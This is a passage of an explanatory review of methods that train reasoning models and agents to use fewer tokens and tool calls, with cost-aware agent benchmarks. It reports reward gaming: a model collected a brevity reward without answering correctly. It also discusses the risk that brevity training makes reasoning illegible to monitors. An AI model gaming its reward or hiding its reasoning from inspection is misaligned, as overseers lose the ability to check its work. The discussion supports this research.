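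There is still a good reason not to penalize wrong answers for length. If a model fails a problem every time, the correctness reward gives it nothing to learn from, and a length penalty on wrong answers gives the shortest one the highest reward. Li and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried Kimi k1.5's formula, which penalizes long wrong answers, and they attribute the collapse to applying the penalty regardless of success. However, they omit the results, and Kimi's developers evidently made the formula work for their own model.

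Lee and colleagues propose a remedy called ACOER, which rewards brevity only in correct answers and adjusts the reward during training. It compares an answer's length with 85 percent of the recent average for correct answers instead of a fixed limit. The weight of the brevity bonus starts at 0.02, rises in steps of 2 percent while accuracy holds, and falls in steps of 5 percent when accuracy has dropped by two points or more.

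After training with ACOER, the model reached 88.4 percent accuracy using 2,134 tokens, 62 percent fewer than before training. On the easiest of five difficulty levels, it used 79 percent fewer tokens with the same accuracy. On the hardest, it used 53 percent fewer, and accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. This appears to be a single run, and one of the two simpler runs with β = 0 also did not collapse, so this does not yet show that ACOER prevents collapse. ACOER's adjustable weight also cancels in all-correct groups, just as γ does, so lowering it would not reduce the pressure toward shorter responses in those groups.

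### Penalties on hard problems

Peng and colleagues argue that the simple rule harms hard problems in two ways. They call the first a diluted baseline. If a share p of the answers in a group is correct, and the correct ones average L̄ tokens, then the advantage of a correct answer before GRPO divides by the standard deviation is

(1 − p) − γ × (ℓ − p × L̄)

The formula compares the answer's length with p × L̄ instead of L̄, because wrong answers earn zero and pull the average down. If two of eight answers are correct, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, then p × L̄ is 0.25 × 5,000 = 1,250 tokens, and both answers count as too long. At γ = 0.00001, their advantages are 0.7225 and 0.7025.

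If the formula compared the two correct answers with their own average of 5,000, their advantages would be 0.76 and 0.74. Dilution lowers both by 0.0375, so the gap between them stays at 0.02. In this example, success on a hard problem counts for about 5 percent less, but dilution doesn't change which correct answer training reinforces more.

Peng and colleagues also object to the fixed penalty per token. At γ = 0.00001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns 0.88 and one of 600 tokens earns 0.994, even if both are as short as the problems allow. Their method, dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), addresses both objections. It calculates separate advantages for correctness and length, compares the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers, and multiplies the length advantage by p, the share of answers that are correct. If one answer in eight is correct,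 the pressure to be brief is an eighth of its full strength.

They tested each part by removing it while training the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0%, 4,662 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
| Full DDCA | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
| Lengths compared across the whole group | 86.5%, 3,973 tokens | 25.4%, 11,111 tokens |
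| No adjustment for difficulty | 86.3%, 3,044 tokens | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens |

Comparing lengths across the whole group mainly reduced the token savings. This fits poorly with the claim that dilution penalizes correct answers too heavily, and Peng and colleagues themselves describe the effect as a weaker push for efficiency. Removing the adjustment for difficulty lowered the AIME 2025 score by 4.6 points. That is less than one and a half of the set's 30 problems, so the evidence for the adjustment is suggestive at best.

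The simple linear length penalty reduced accuracy most on easy problems. When Peng and colleagues used it with GRPO to train the same DeepSeek model, accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 81.2 to 76.1 percent and response length fell from 1,683 tokens to 421. DeepScaleR's accuracy fell from 86.9 to 77.2 percent and its response length from 1,700 tokens to 224. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the DeepSeek model gained 1.4 points and DeepScaleR lost 3.6. This pattern suggests that the magnified pressure from all-correct groups is a more likely cause than a penalty that is too high for hard problems.

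DDCA avoided most of this damage. With it, DeepScaleR kept its GSM8K score of 86.9 percent while using 672 tokens, 60 percent fewer than before. DDCA doesn't divide the final advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the weight on its length term controls how strongly training favors short answers. For four correct answers of 900 to 1,200 tokens, the smallest weight that Peng and colleagues tested gives advantages between −0.08 and +0.08, compared with ±1.34 under GRPO. But DDCA does divide lengths by their spread, so four correct answers of 999 to 1,002 tokens would get almost the same advantages as the first four, and the method could still penalize trivial differences in length.

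### Does shorter reasoning leave less to inspect?

People read a model's chain of thought to find mistakes and check for misbehavior. For this to work, the chain must be legible, meaning that a reader can follow how it leads to the answer or action. Training that rewards brevity could teach the model to skip steps a reader needs or to replace sentences with private shorthand.

Researchers who train models to be brief have raised this risk themselves. Lee and colleagues warn that shorter reasoning could reduce transparency and that concise output can "mask brittle reasoning". They advise against relying on token savings alone in safety-critical uses. Li and colleagues advise developers to watch for cutting too much where people need the full reasoning to verify a result.

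Li and colleagues also give an example of such a cut. They asked the model they had trained with Arora and Zanette's formula to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. The correct answer is −2 + 7i, but the model answered −2i, and its entire reasoning was one garbled line of sines and cosines. A reader can tell that something went wrong but has no steps to show what method the model was using.

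Shorter reasoning need not have this effect. A chain that solves 2 plus 3 thirteen times is no easier to inspect than one that solves it once, and a reader may overlook an important step among the repetitions. The effect depends on which text training removes. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the chain came after the final answer first appeared. This share was about 40 percent in correct responses from the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 20 to 28 percent in models trained with other efficiency methods. These figures come from slightly different sets of problems, but they suggest that training removed a larger share of the repetition than of the reasoning that led to the answer.

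OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, also warns of less legible text. Messages between agents may contain grammar or spacing errors, so the guide supplies a prompt that tells the model to keep them legible because a human may read them. These messages are separate from the hidden chain of thought, and OpenAI does not attribute the errors to training for brevity. The errors could equally come from training agents on tasks where only another agent has to understand the message.

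Length training is therefore a plausible cause of less legible reasoning, but these studies do not show that it is the cause. Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues measured accuracy and token counts, which can both look good even as the text becomes harder to follow. To test the link directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a length penalty and one without, and compare how often readers or monitoring software detect planted errors and misbehaviour in each copy's reasoning. They would also have to compare chains of similar length, to separate the effect of less text from that of less clear writing.

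## How are agents trained to make fewer tool calls?

A penalty on tool calls is harder to set than a penalty on text, because an agent can skip every call and still guess. Suppose a question takes ten calls to research, and the agent answers it correctly 60 percent of the time with the research and 30 percent of the time without. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, minus 0.05 for each call, researching gives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same as guessing. With a slightly higher penalty, training would favour guessing and halve the agent's accuracy. The same penalty does no harm on a sum that the agent can work out unaided, because it doesn't need any calls. A good penalty therefore depends on how many calls a task needs, which developers rarely know.

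### A target taken from the agent's own runs

OTC-PO, which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced, estimates the number from the agent's own attempts. In the GRPO version, the target n is the fewest calls in any correct run in the group. If a later pass through the training data produces a correct run with fewer calls, n drops to that number. A correct run with m calls earns

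sin(π × m / (m + n)) if n is above zero, and cos(π × m / (2m + c)) if n is zero and m is not

where c is the limit on calls. A correct run with no calls earns 1, and a wrong run earns nothing however few calls it makes. Wang and colleagues also tried adding the reward for few calls to the reward for correctness, and the model learned to collect the first without answering correctly.

With a limit of four calls, the formulas give these rewards for a correct run:

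| Fewest calls in a correct run so far | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The reward for the same two-call run falls from 1.00 to 0.71 as the target moves, although the question still needs as many calls as before. The target can only go down, so a single lucky guess without tools sets it to zero for the rest of training. The target can also stay too high if an agent always searches three times out of habit, because no group then contains a shorter run and three calls keep earning the full reward. Fang and Sun (2026) raise this second problem in *AdaTIR*.

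The PPO version of OTC-PO has only one run per question, so it uses the formula for n = 0 throughout. In the first tests, it cut a 7-billion-parameter search agent from 3.28 calls to 1.04 on a set of factual questions, while accuracy fell from 44.9 to 44.6 percent. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained the same way lost almost five points of accuracy, but gained four with the GRPO version.

Wang and colleagues also report "tool productivity", the number of correct answers per tool call. It grows without limit as the number of calls approaches zero. An agent that answered 10 percent of questions correctly and made one call per hundred questions would score 10, while their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.43.

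### Charging less on hard questions

Later methods vary the price with the difficulty of the question. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make sure that at least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question use no tools, so that training always tests whether the model can manage alone. They then multiply the reward R by a factor that depends on d, the share of attempts that were wrong:

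R′ = [d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)] × R

Extra calls are those beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. For example, if β = 0.5, a correct attempt with two extra calls keeps 45 percent of its reward when 14 of the 16 attempts were right, and 92 percent when only 2 were.

On four sets of search questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called EAPO, averaged 2.08 calls, compared with 2.87 with ordinary GRPO, and its answers were better. On five mathematics sets, calls did not fall (0.96 with GRPO and 0.99 with EAPO). The trained model still made about one call per problem on GSM8K, even though it had solved 90 percent of those problems without any tool before training.

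Fang and Sun's method, AdaTIR, did remove those calls. It penalizes calls only in correct runs, and only on questions that the model answers correctly more than a fifth of the time. It also limits how much the penalty can change the advantage. Otherwise, when every run in a group is correct, the number of calls alone would determine the advantages, as length does under a length penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 0.83 calls per GSM8K problem to 0.02, and its accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 percent. On AIME 2024 it made 28 percent fewer calls and gained three points. With tools switched off, it beat the GRPO model on AIME 2024 by 4.8 points, so it had apparently learned to do some of the tools' work itself.

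AdaTIR estimates a question's difficulty from attempts in which the model can use tools. If the model always answers a question correctly, but only by looking the answer up, AdaTIR treats the question as easy and penalizes the lookup. EAPO avoids this problem because its attempts without tools would fail on such a question, so the fewest calls in a correct attempt would be one.

Developers who generate their own tasks can set the limit on tool calls from a known solution. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes an agent only when it makes more than 1.5 times as many calls as the solution contains, such as more than six calls on a four-call task. Removing this penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about nine points. But the rest of the reward gives the agent credit for matching steps of the solution, which encourages extra calls, so the penalty may matter less in training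 without that credit. *Act Wisely* (Yan et al., 2026) instead separates the training signals for accuracy and efficiency, so that an agent learns first to solve tasks and then to make fewer calls. The resulting model, Metis, reportedly makes far fewer calls and is more accurate.

### Budgets imposed only at inference

A developer can also limit calls without training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents a hard cap on searches and another on page visits. Their Budget Tracker adds a note after every tool result, stating how much of each budget the agent has used and how much remains. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions:

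| Set-up | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the tracker and a cap of 10, the agent was as accurate as it had been with a cap of 100, and it cost 31 percent less. At the same cap, however, the agent searched slightly more and cost more with the tracker than without it. Without the tracker, the agent stopped after an average of 14 searches even when it was allowed 100, so it often gave up too early on these questions.

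Liu and colleagues built a larger system, BATS, in which the agent plans around the remaining budget and checks each proposed answer before deciding whether to continue, change direction or stop. With a cap of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised accuracy from 12.6 to 24.6 percent. A version that stopped at the first verified answer scored 18.7 percent, so about half of the gain came from using the remaining budget to start new attempts. BATS mostly helps an agent spend a given budget well, and the user still has to choose that budget.

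A stated budget can also fail to change a smaller model's behaviour. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) put a budget in the prompt of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and run code. The model's calls rose from 8.26 to 8.50 per question, and its success rate fell from 40.2 to 35.4 percent. The prompt gave no running count of the calls left, so it was a weaker aid than Budget Tracker.

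### How many calls could the agent have skipped?

CARE-PO is a training method that fixes a budget for each task before training starts. Ye and colleagues first examined 221 GAIA trajectories from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. In 82.8 percent of them, the agent could have deleted at least one call or merged it with a neighbouring one without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. Across all the trajectories, 68.0 percent of calls were removable in this way. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2 percent of its trajectories, compared with 85.7 percent for the smaller one.

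Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled which calls were removable. For a second collection of runs, its prompt included the whole run and the reference answer. A judge with that information can mark a search as removable because it led nowhere, even though the agent could only learn that by searching. The figure of 68 percent probably overstates what an agent could have avoided. Ye and colleagues checked the judge against a mechanical test for near-identical calls, and it marked 99.8 percent of those calls as removable. But they made up only about a sixth of the calls in that collection, and the other labels had no independent check.

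Ye and colleagues sorted the waste in the 183 affected trajectories into three forms:

| Form of waste | Share of affected trajectories | Wrong answers in those trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Useful leads that the agent ignores | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one 20-call run, a link to the World Bank table the agent needed appeared in the results of six steps, but the agent never opened it and ran out of calls without answering. Ye and colleagues conclude that repeats and ignored leads do more harm than calls that return nothing new. But agents also repeat themselves more when they are stuck on a hard question, so some of the repetition may be a result of failure rather than its cause.

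### A budget fixed before training

For each training task, Ye and colleagues start from a successful run in a public collection. A judge model reduces the run to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the reference budget, B. The judge also lists the evidence those steps must find. A second prompt checks that an agent could finish within the budget. The 300 tasks used in training had budgets of 3 to 5 calls, while the original runs had made 7 to 12. The budget for each task stays fixed, even as the agent's runs get shorter.

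The reward is the value of the result multiplied by an efficiency factor:

R = V × [1 + λ × tanh(γ × (1 − u))]

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + share of the evidence not found

V is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.30 for a wrong one, depending on the evidence the agent found. Because tanh ranges from −1 to 1, the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5 when λ = 0.5. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.45 and a correct one at least 0.5, so an agent can never increase its reward by giving up correctness to save calls.

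The value of γ sets the price of a call and depends on a tag in the prompt. The low-effort tag tells the agent to prefer fewer calls, and γ is 1.5. The high-effort tag allows extra calls that are likely to help, and γ is 0.67. Without a tag, γ is 1. Each training run gets one of these settings at random, so a single model learns all of them. With a budget of five, correct runs earn:

| Correct run | u | High effort | No tag | Low effort |
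|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 calls, all evidence found | 0.6 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 5 calls, all evidence found | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 calls, all evidence found | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 10 calls, 2 of them repeats, all evidence found | 2.4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 3 calls, half the evidence found | 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| No calls, no evidence found | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

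The penalty for missing evidence keeps a lucky guess from earning the top reward. However, an agent that already knows an answer earns a reward of 1.00 for giving it immediately and 1.19 for first making three calls to document it. This suits research in which the user wants sources, but it would teach an agent to look up things it already knows, which AdaTIR tries to prevent.

As a further safeguard, Ye and colleagues add the original successful run to each group of eight runs by the agent. If all eight call no tools and answer wrongly, their rewards are all zero, and without the ninth run GRPO would have nothing to compare. If the ninth run earns 0.55, the eight failures get an advantage of −0.35 each and the successful run gets +2.83, so training pushes the agent back towards using its tools. When the agent's own runs do better than the original, the method sets the original's negative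 advantages to zero, so the original doesn't directly affect the update.

### Results on GAIA and on new questions

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 and tested them on 165 GAIA questions with a cap of 20 calls. They also trained each size with their own implementation of OTC-PO. The table gives success rates and average calls per question:

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
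|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

In five of the six CARE-PO settings, the success rate rose and the number of calls fell. The exception was the 9B model at low effort, which made 59 percent fewer calls with about the same success rate. The largest gain in success rate, 6.1 points, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the smallest, 3.4 points, amounts to only about six questions.

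Token use also fell. At low effort, the 9B model processed 67 percent less text over a run, a larger drop than in its tool calls, because it had less output to reread as well.

More than half of the 9B model's saving came from runs that had previously hit the 20-call cap, almost all of which failed. Many ended in loops of repeated calls. Software that blocks identical calls might achieve part of this saving without training, but Ye and colleagues did not compare CARE-PO with such a rule. By the judge's labels, 21 percent of the calls that training removed were necessary, or about one per question. On the 37 questions that the model answered correctly in every run before and after training, calls still fell by 57.5 percent, so the saving did not come only from giving up on hard questions.

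High effort improved the success rate only for the 9B model. At 4B, the high setting used 50 percent more calls than the low one for the same success rate, and at 27B it used more calls and did slightly worse. Much of the difference in calls comes from the wording of the tags. On the 9B model, the tags alone produced a gap of 0.8 calls before training, and the gap was the same after training with the same tool-call penalty for both settings. Training with different penalties widened it only to 1.0, but raised success at high effort from 40.6 to 43.8 percent, a difference of about five questions.

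Ye and colleagues also tested the models on four sets of questions that mostly require combining two facts, where agents have fewer calls to spare. The 27B and 4B models showed no significant loss, and the 4B model improved on three of the sets at high effort. The 9B model lost accuracy on all four sets at both effort settings. On one set, its success rate fell from 75.8 percent to 63.2 percent at low effort and 70.4 percent at high effort. Ye and colleagues combine success rate and number of calls into one score, success × (1 − calls / 20). At 9B, OTC-PO scored higher than both CARE-PO settings on all four sets. The 9B model had cut its calls the most, to 23 percent of their earlier level at low effort. All three sizes trained on the same tasks, so the tasks alone don't explain why the 9B model cut too many calls.

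### Agents that stop calling tools

OTC-PO failed on the largest model, a 27B agent, which averaged only 0.01 tool calls per run after 300 training steps. The scores in the table come from a version saved before the agent stopped calling tools. In a longer training run of 1,000 steps, the agent again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. Under the same conditions, CARE-PO agents settled at about three calls per run.

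The moving target is a plausible explanation. Once the agent has correctly guessed the answer to a question without tools, every call on that question lowers its reward, and it can learn to stop calling tools even on questions it cannot guess. When no run in a group makes a call, GRPO has no example from which the agent could relearn that calls help, as in the collapses under length penalties.

The collapse did not occur at 4B or 9B, and Ye and colleagues trained the 27B models with a learning rate two thirds higher than the smaller ones. CARE-PO stayed stable at the same higher rate. It differs from OTC-PO in its fixed budget, its penalty for missing evidence, the added successful run and the effort tags, but no experiment at 27B removed these one at a time. At 9B, removing the penalty for missing evidence raised the average number of calls from 3.4 to 4.0, almost entirely in runs that ended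 with a wrong answer. The penalty therefore reduced calls overall in that model, so the fixed budget or the added successful run is a more likely reason why the 27B agent kept using its tools.

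## What do agent benchmarks show when they report cost with accuracy?

A leaderboard that ranks agents only by accuracy favours those allowed the most attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues, therefore argued that agent evaluations must control for cost. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) summarises the argument by saying that, without such a control, agents can "chase tiny gains with unbounded API calls".

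Suppose an agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark on 90 percent of its attempts and the other half on only 10 percent. Each attempt costs $1, and the agent tries again whenever it detects a failure:

| Attempts allowed | Accuracy | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1.00 |
| 5 | 70% | $2.60 |
| 20 | 94% | $4.95 |

Every row uses the same model, but a ranking by accuracy would put the 20-attempt version 44 points ahead of the single-attempt version. A single attempt costs $2 per solved task, while going from 5 attempts to 20 costs about $10 per additional solved task.

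Real agents gain less from retries, because a model that has misread a task will often misread it again. They also need some way to detect a failure, since a deployed agent has no benchmark grader to check its first answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running coding agents, recommends labelling an experiment "oracle-assisted" if it retries only because the grader marked the first answer wrong.

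*AI Agents That Matter* tested two simple retry methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The first, plain retrying, asks GPT-4 again when its program fails the example tests. The second, warming, also makes the model's output more random with each attempt. Averaged over five runs, plain retrying solved 92.0 percent of the problems for a total of $2.51, and warming solved 93.2 percent for $2.45. A more elaborate agent would have to improve on these figures to justify its design. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this kind of comparison, though it cites only one re-evaluation study.

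### How to read a Pareto frontier

Take four invented agents that attempt the same tasks:

| Agent | Success rate | Average cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| B | 55% | $0.50 | $0.91 |
| C | 50% | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| D | 80% | $0.90 | $1.13 |

B solves more tasks than C for less money, so there is no reason to choose C. No agent beats A, B or D on both accuracy and cost, so these three form the Pareto frontier.

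B is still a poor choice. A user who randomly sends half the tasks to A and half to D pays an average of $0.50 and solves 60 percent, five points more than B solves at the same price. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore plots the convex hull of the frontier, a line that connects only the agents no such mixture can beat and that passes above B.

Cost per success is the average cost divided by the success rate, so it again includes failed runs. A has the lowest cost per success but leaves 60 percent of the tasks unsolved. D costs $0.80 more per task than A and solves 40 more tasks in every hundred, or $2 for each additional success. D is therefore the better choice only if a solved task is worth more than $2. This assumes that a failure does no harm beyond the bill for the run, which isn't true if someone acts on a wrong answer.

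Chance also affects which agents appear on a measured frontier. In the HumanEval test, warming had a higher average accuracy and a lower average cost than plain retrying, which would exclude plain retrying from the frontier. But the two methods' ranges across the five runs overlapped in both accuracy and cost, so plain retrying might be on the frontier in another test.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

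Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, applied these ideas on a much larger scale, running agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000. The most expensive model run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model per token, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they estimated it would cost $20,000.

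On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, in seven of the nine. An ordinary Pareto frontier always includes the cheapest agent, however few tasks it solves, so being on it doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens, and this low price probably explains most of its appearances.

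On one science benchmark, GPT-5 solved 30 percent of the tasks, while o4-mini solved 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5's extra cost per additional task solved was therefore about 36 times o4-mini's average cost per solved task, and the three-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. They say in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect accuracy to be lower in about half of the comparisons and tied in some others, so the result is better evidence that the extra reasoning was often wasted than that it did harm.

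The frontier also changed when Kapoor and colleagues measured tokens instead of dollars. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the dollar frontier in only one, because its price per token cancelled the advantage of its token efficiency. Prices can also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80 percent after its release, which could have moved it onto a dollar frontier without any change in the model.

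### Fewer tokens at a higher price

In 2026, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DataSpace*, found a case in which tokens and dollars pointed in opposite directions. Their benchmark has 410 data-analysis tasks. An agent gets a question and a folder of spreadsheets, databases, long documents and sometimes videos, and must return a complete table of results. An extra or missing column makes the answer wrong. They ran six models with the same agent software. The results for three of them were:

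| Model | Accuracy | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 66.34% | $0.169 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.63% | $0.200 | $0.31 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 39.27% | $0.011 | $0.03 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved only seven fewer tasks than xAI's Grok 4.5 while using 74.2 percent fewer tokens, 50.3 percent fewer actions and 39.2 percent less time. It is on the frontier when accuracy is compared with any of these three measures. It is not on the frontier for dollar cost, because Grok solved more tasks for less money. The figures imply that an average token cost about 4.6 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol as with Grok.

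Someone paying for the work needs the dollar figures, while a researcher studying overthinking needs the token counts, because a cheap run can still contain a great deal of unnecessary text. MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi, had by far the lowest cost per success of the three, but it got three fifths of the tasks wrong. Its price advantage could disappear if a person had to check every table.

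### How to count cached tokens

Even a token count depends on how it treats cached input. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, give each kind of token its own weight:

cost = w₁ × new input + w₂ × cached input + w₃ × output

Their benchmark has 722 kernels, short pieces of performance-critical code that an agent tries to make faster. They calculate the cost in three ways. The "billed" weights are 1, 0.1 and 1, the "effective" weights are 1, 0 and 1, and the "total" weights are 1, 1 and 1. Here are two invented runs, one with many short turns and one with a few long ones. The last row uses the prices of GPT-6 Astra, which are $10 per million tokens for new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output, and leaves out the surcharge for cache writes:

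| Measure | Many short turns | Few long turns |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Output | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Billed weights | 350,000 | 330,000 |
| Effective weights | 150,000 | 280,000 |
| Total weights | 2,150,000 | 780,000 |
| Price in dollars | $5.50 | $7.30 |

The run with many turns has almost three times the weighted token count of the run with longer turns under the total weights, but about half under the effective weights. Under the billed weights, the two counts are close, with the run with longer turns slightly lower, although that run would cost a third more in dollars. The billed weights don't match the dollar cost because they count an output token the same as a new input token, although an output token costs five times as much.

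Budanaz and colleagues found a similar disagreement in their own results. They ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code and in OpenHands, another piece of agent software. By effective weights, OpenHands cost 1.04 times as much as Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant. By total weights, Claude Code cost 2.34 times as much as OpenHands. Researchers who published only one of these figures could accurately describe OpenHands as either no cheaper or much cheaper, depending on which figure they chose.

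Step counts can also be misleading. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested agents on 420 office tasks with two ways of presenting the available tools. One put every tool's full description in the prompt, and the other had the agent search for the tools it needed. Searching added a median of 4.7 steps per task and 1.1 points of accuracy. The paper reports steps but not tokens or dollars. Each office environment has 135 to 198 tools, and when the prompt includes all their descriptions, the model has to reread them at every step. An agent that searches could therefore take more steps and still process less text.

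### When less reasoning takes longer

Users also have to wait for an agent to finish, and one that reasons less does not always finish sooner. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard commands. They ran every agent on the same kind of virtual machine and started timing when it received the instruction. To save money, they used subsets of existing benchmarks, including 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, chosen to rank the agents in nearly the same order as the full set.

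On OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash Preview performed much worse at low effort than at medium:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 1,598 | 56.0 | 492 seconds |
| Medium | 57.6% | 4,125 | 32.5 | 268 seconds |

At low effort, the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It wrote 61 percent fewer tokens but took almost twice as long, so counting only output tokens would make the low setting look efficient.

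A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, showed ordinary overthinking on the same tasks. It scored 91.6 percent at both low and medium effort, but medium effort doubled the time and the cost. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder benchmark, medium effort raised its score from 35.3 to 59.9 percent. High effort added another 0.2 points but took 49 percent longer and cost 72 percent more than medium. The best effort level, like the best token budget, depends on the tasks, so a user can't determine it from a general leaderboard.

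The best model also depended on the tasks. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched GPT-6 Astra's best score in about the same time, for $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra at high effort scored 75.0 percent at $7.39 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort scored 59.9 percent at $2.91. Astra therefore cost about $30 more for each additional task's worth of credit, which isn't quite the cost of an additional success because the scores include partial credit.

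Aggarwal and colleagues caution that times and costs reflect the providers' services during the tests. A provider can change its prices or server speed, and either change would move an agent on these charts.

### Cost per task on public leaderboards

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, added per-task metrics to its Intelligence Index in June 2026. The index combines results from several benchmarks into one score, and the cost per task is a weighted average over the tasks in it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at their highest settings:

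| Model | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 | 78,000 |

Astra reached the same score at 43 percent of the cost and with about a third of the output tokens. At $50 per million tokens, its output would account for about $1.35 of the $3.26, so more than half of the cost presumably came from input. At low effort, Astra cost $0.82 per task, and every effort level was on the cost frontier.

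The company's separate index of coding agents also shows that using fewer tokens doesn't always cost less. Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 15 percent more, at $7.09. Astra's price is 2.5 times Sol's for every kind of token. If it had used a third as many of each kind, it would have cost about a sixth less than Sol, so it probably saved mostly on cheap cached input. Astra also scored seven points higher.

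An average cost per task covers very different kinds of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index, the newest, combines nine evaluations. One has 3,000 factual questions, and another has 91 business tasks on which an agent can take up to 500 turns. A buyer who needs only one of these kinds of work could pay far more or less than the average. The index score also includes ratings from head-to-head comparisons, so it isn't a success rate, and dividing the cost by it would not give a cost per success. The September figures come from an earlier version and can't be compared with costs under version 5.

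Artificial Analysis estimates what a typical customer would pay by combining the token counts that providers report with live measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache. This estimate may differ from the actual bill for the test. It makes sense for comparing providers, but a customer whose requests rarely reuse earlier text would pay more than the estimate.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles, also lists a cost per task next to each score. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives ARC-AGI-2 results for two models that newer ones have since replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 77.1 percent of the puzzles at $0.96 per puzzle attempted, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.2 percent at $3.47. Dividing cost by the share solved gives $1.25 and $5.01 per solved puzzle. This calculation is more meaningful here than for a combined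 index because each answer is either right or wrong.

### Agents that are cheap because they fail

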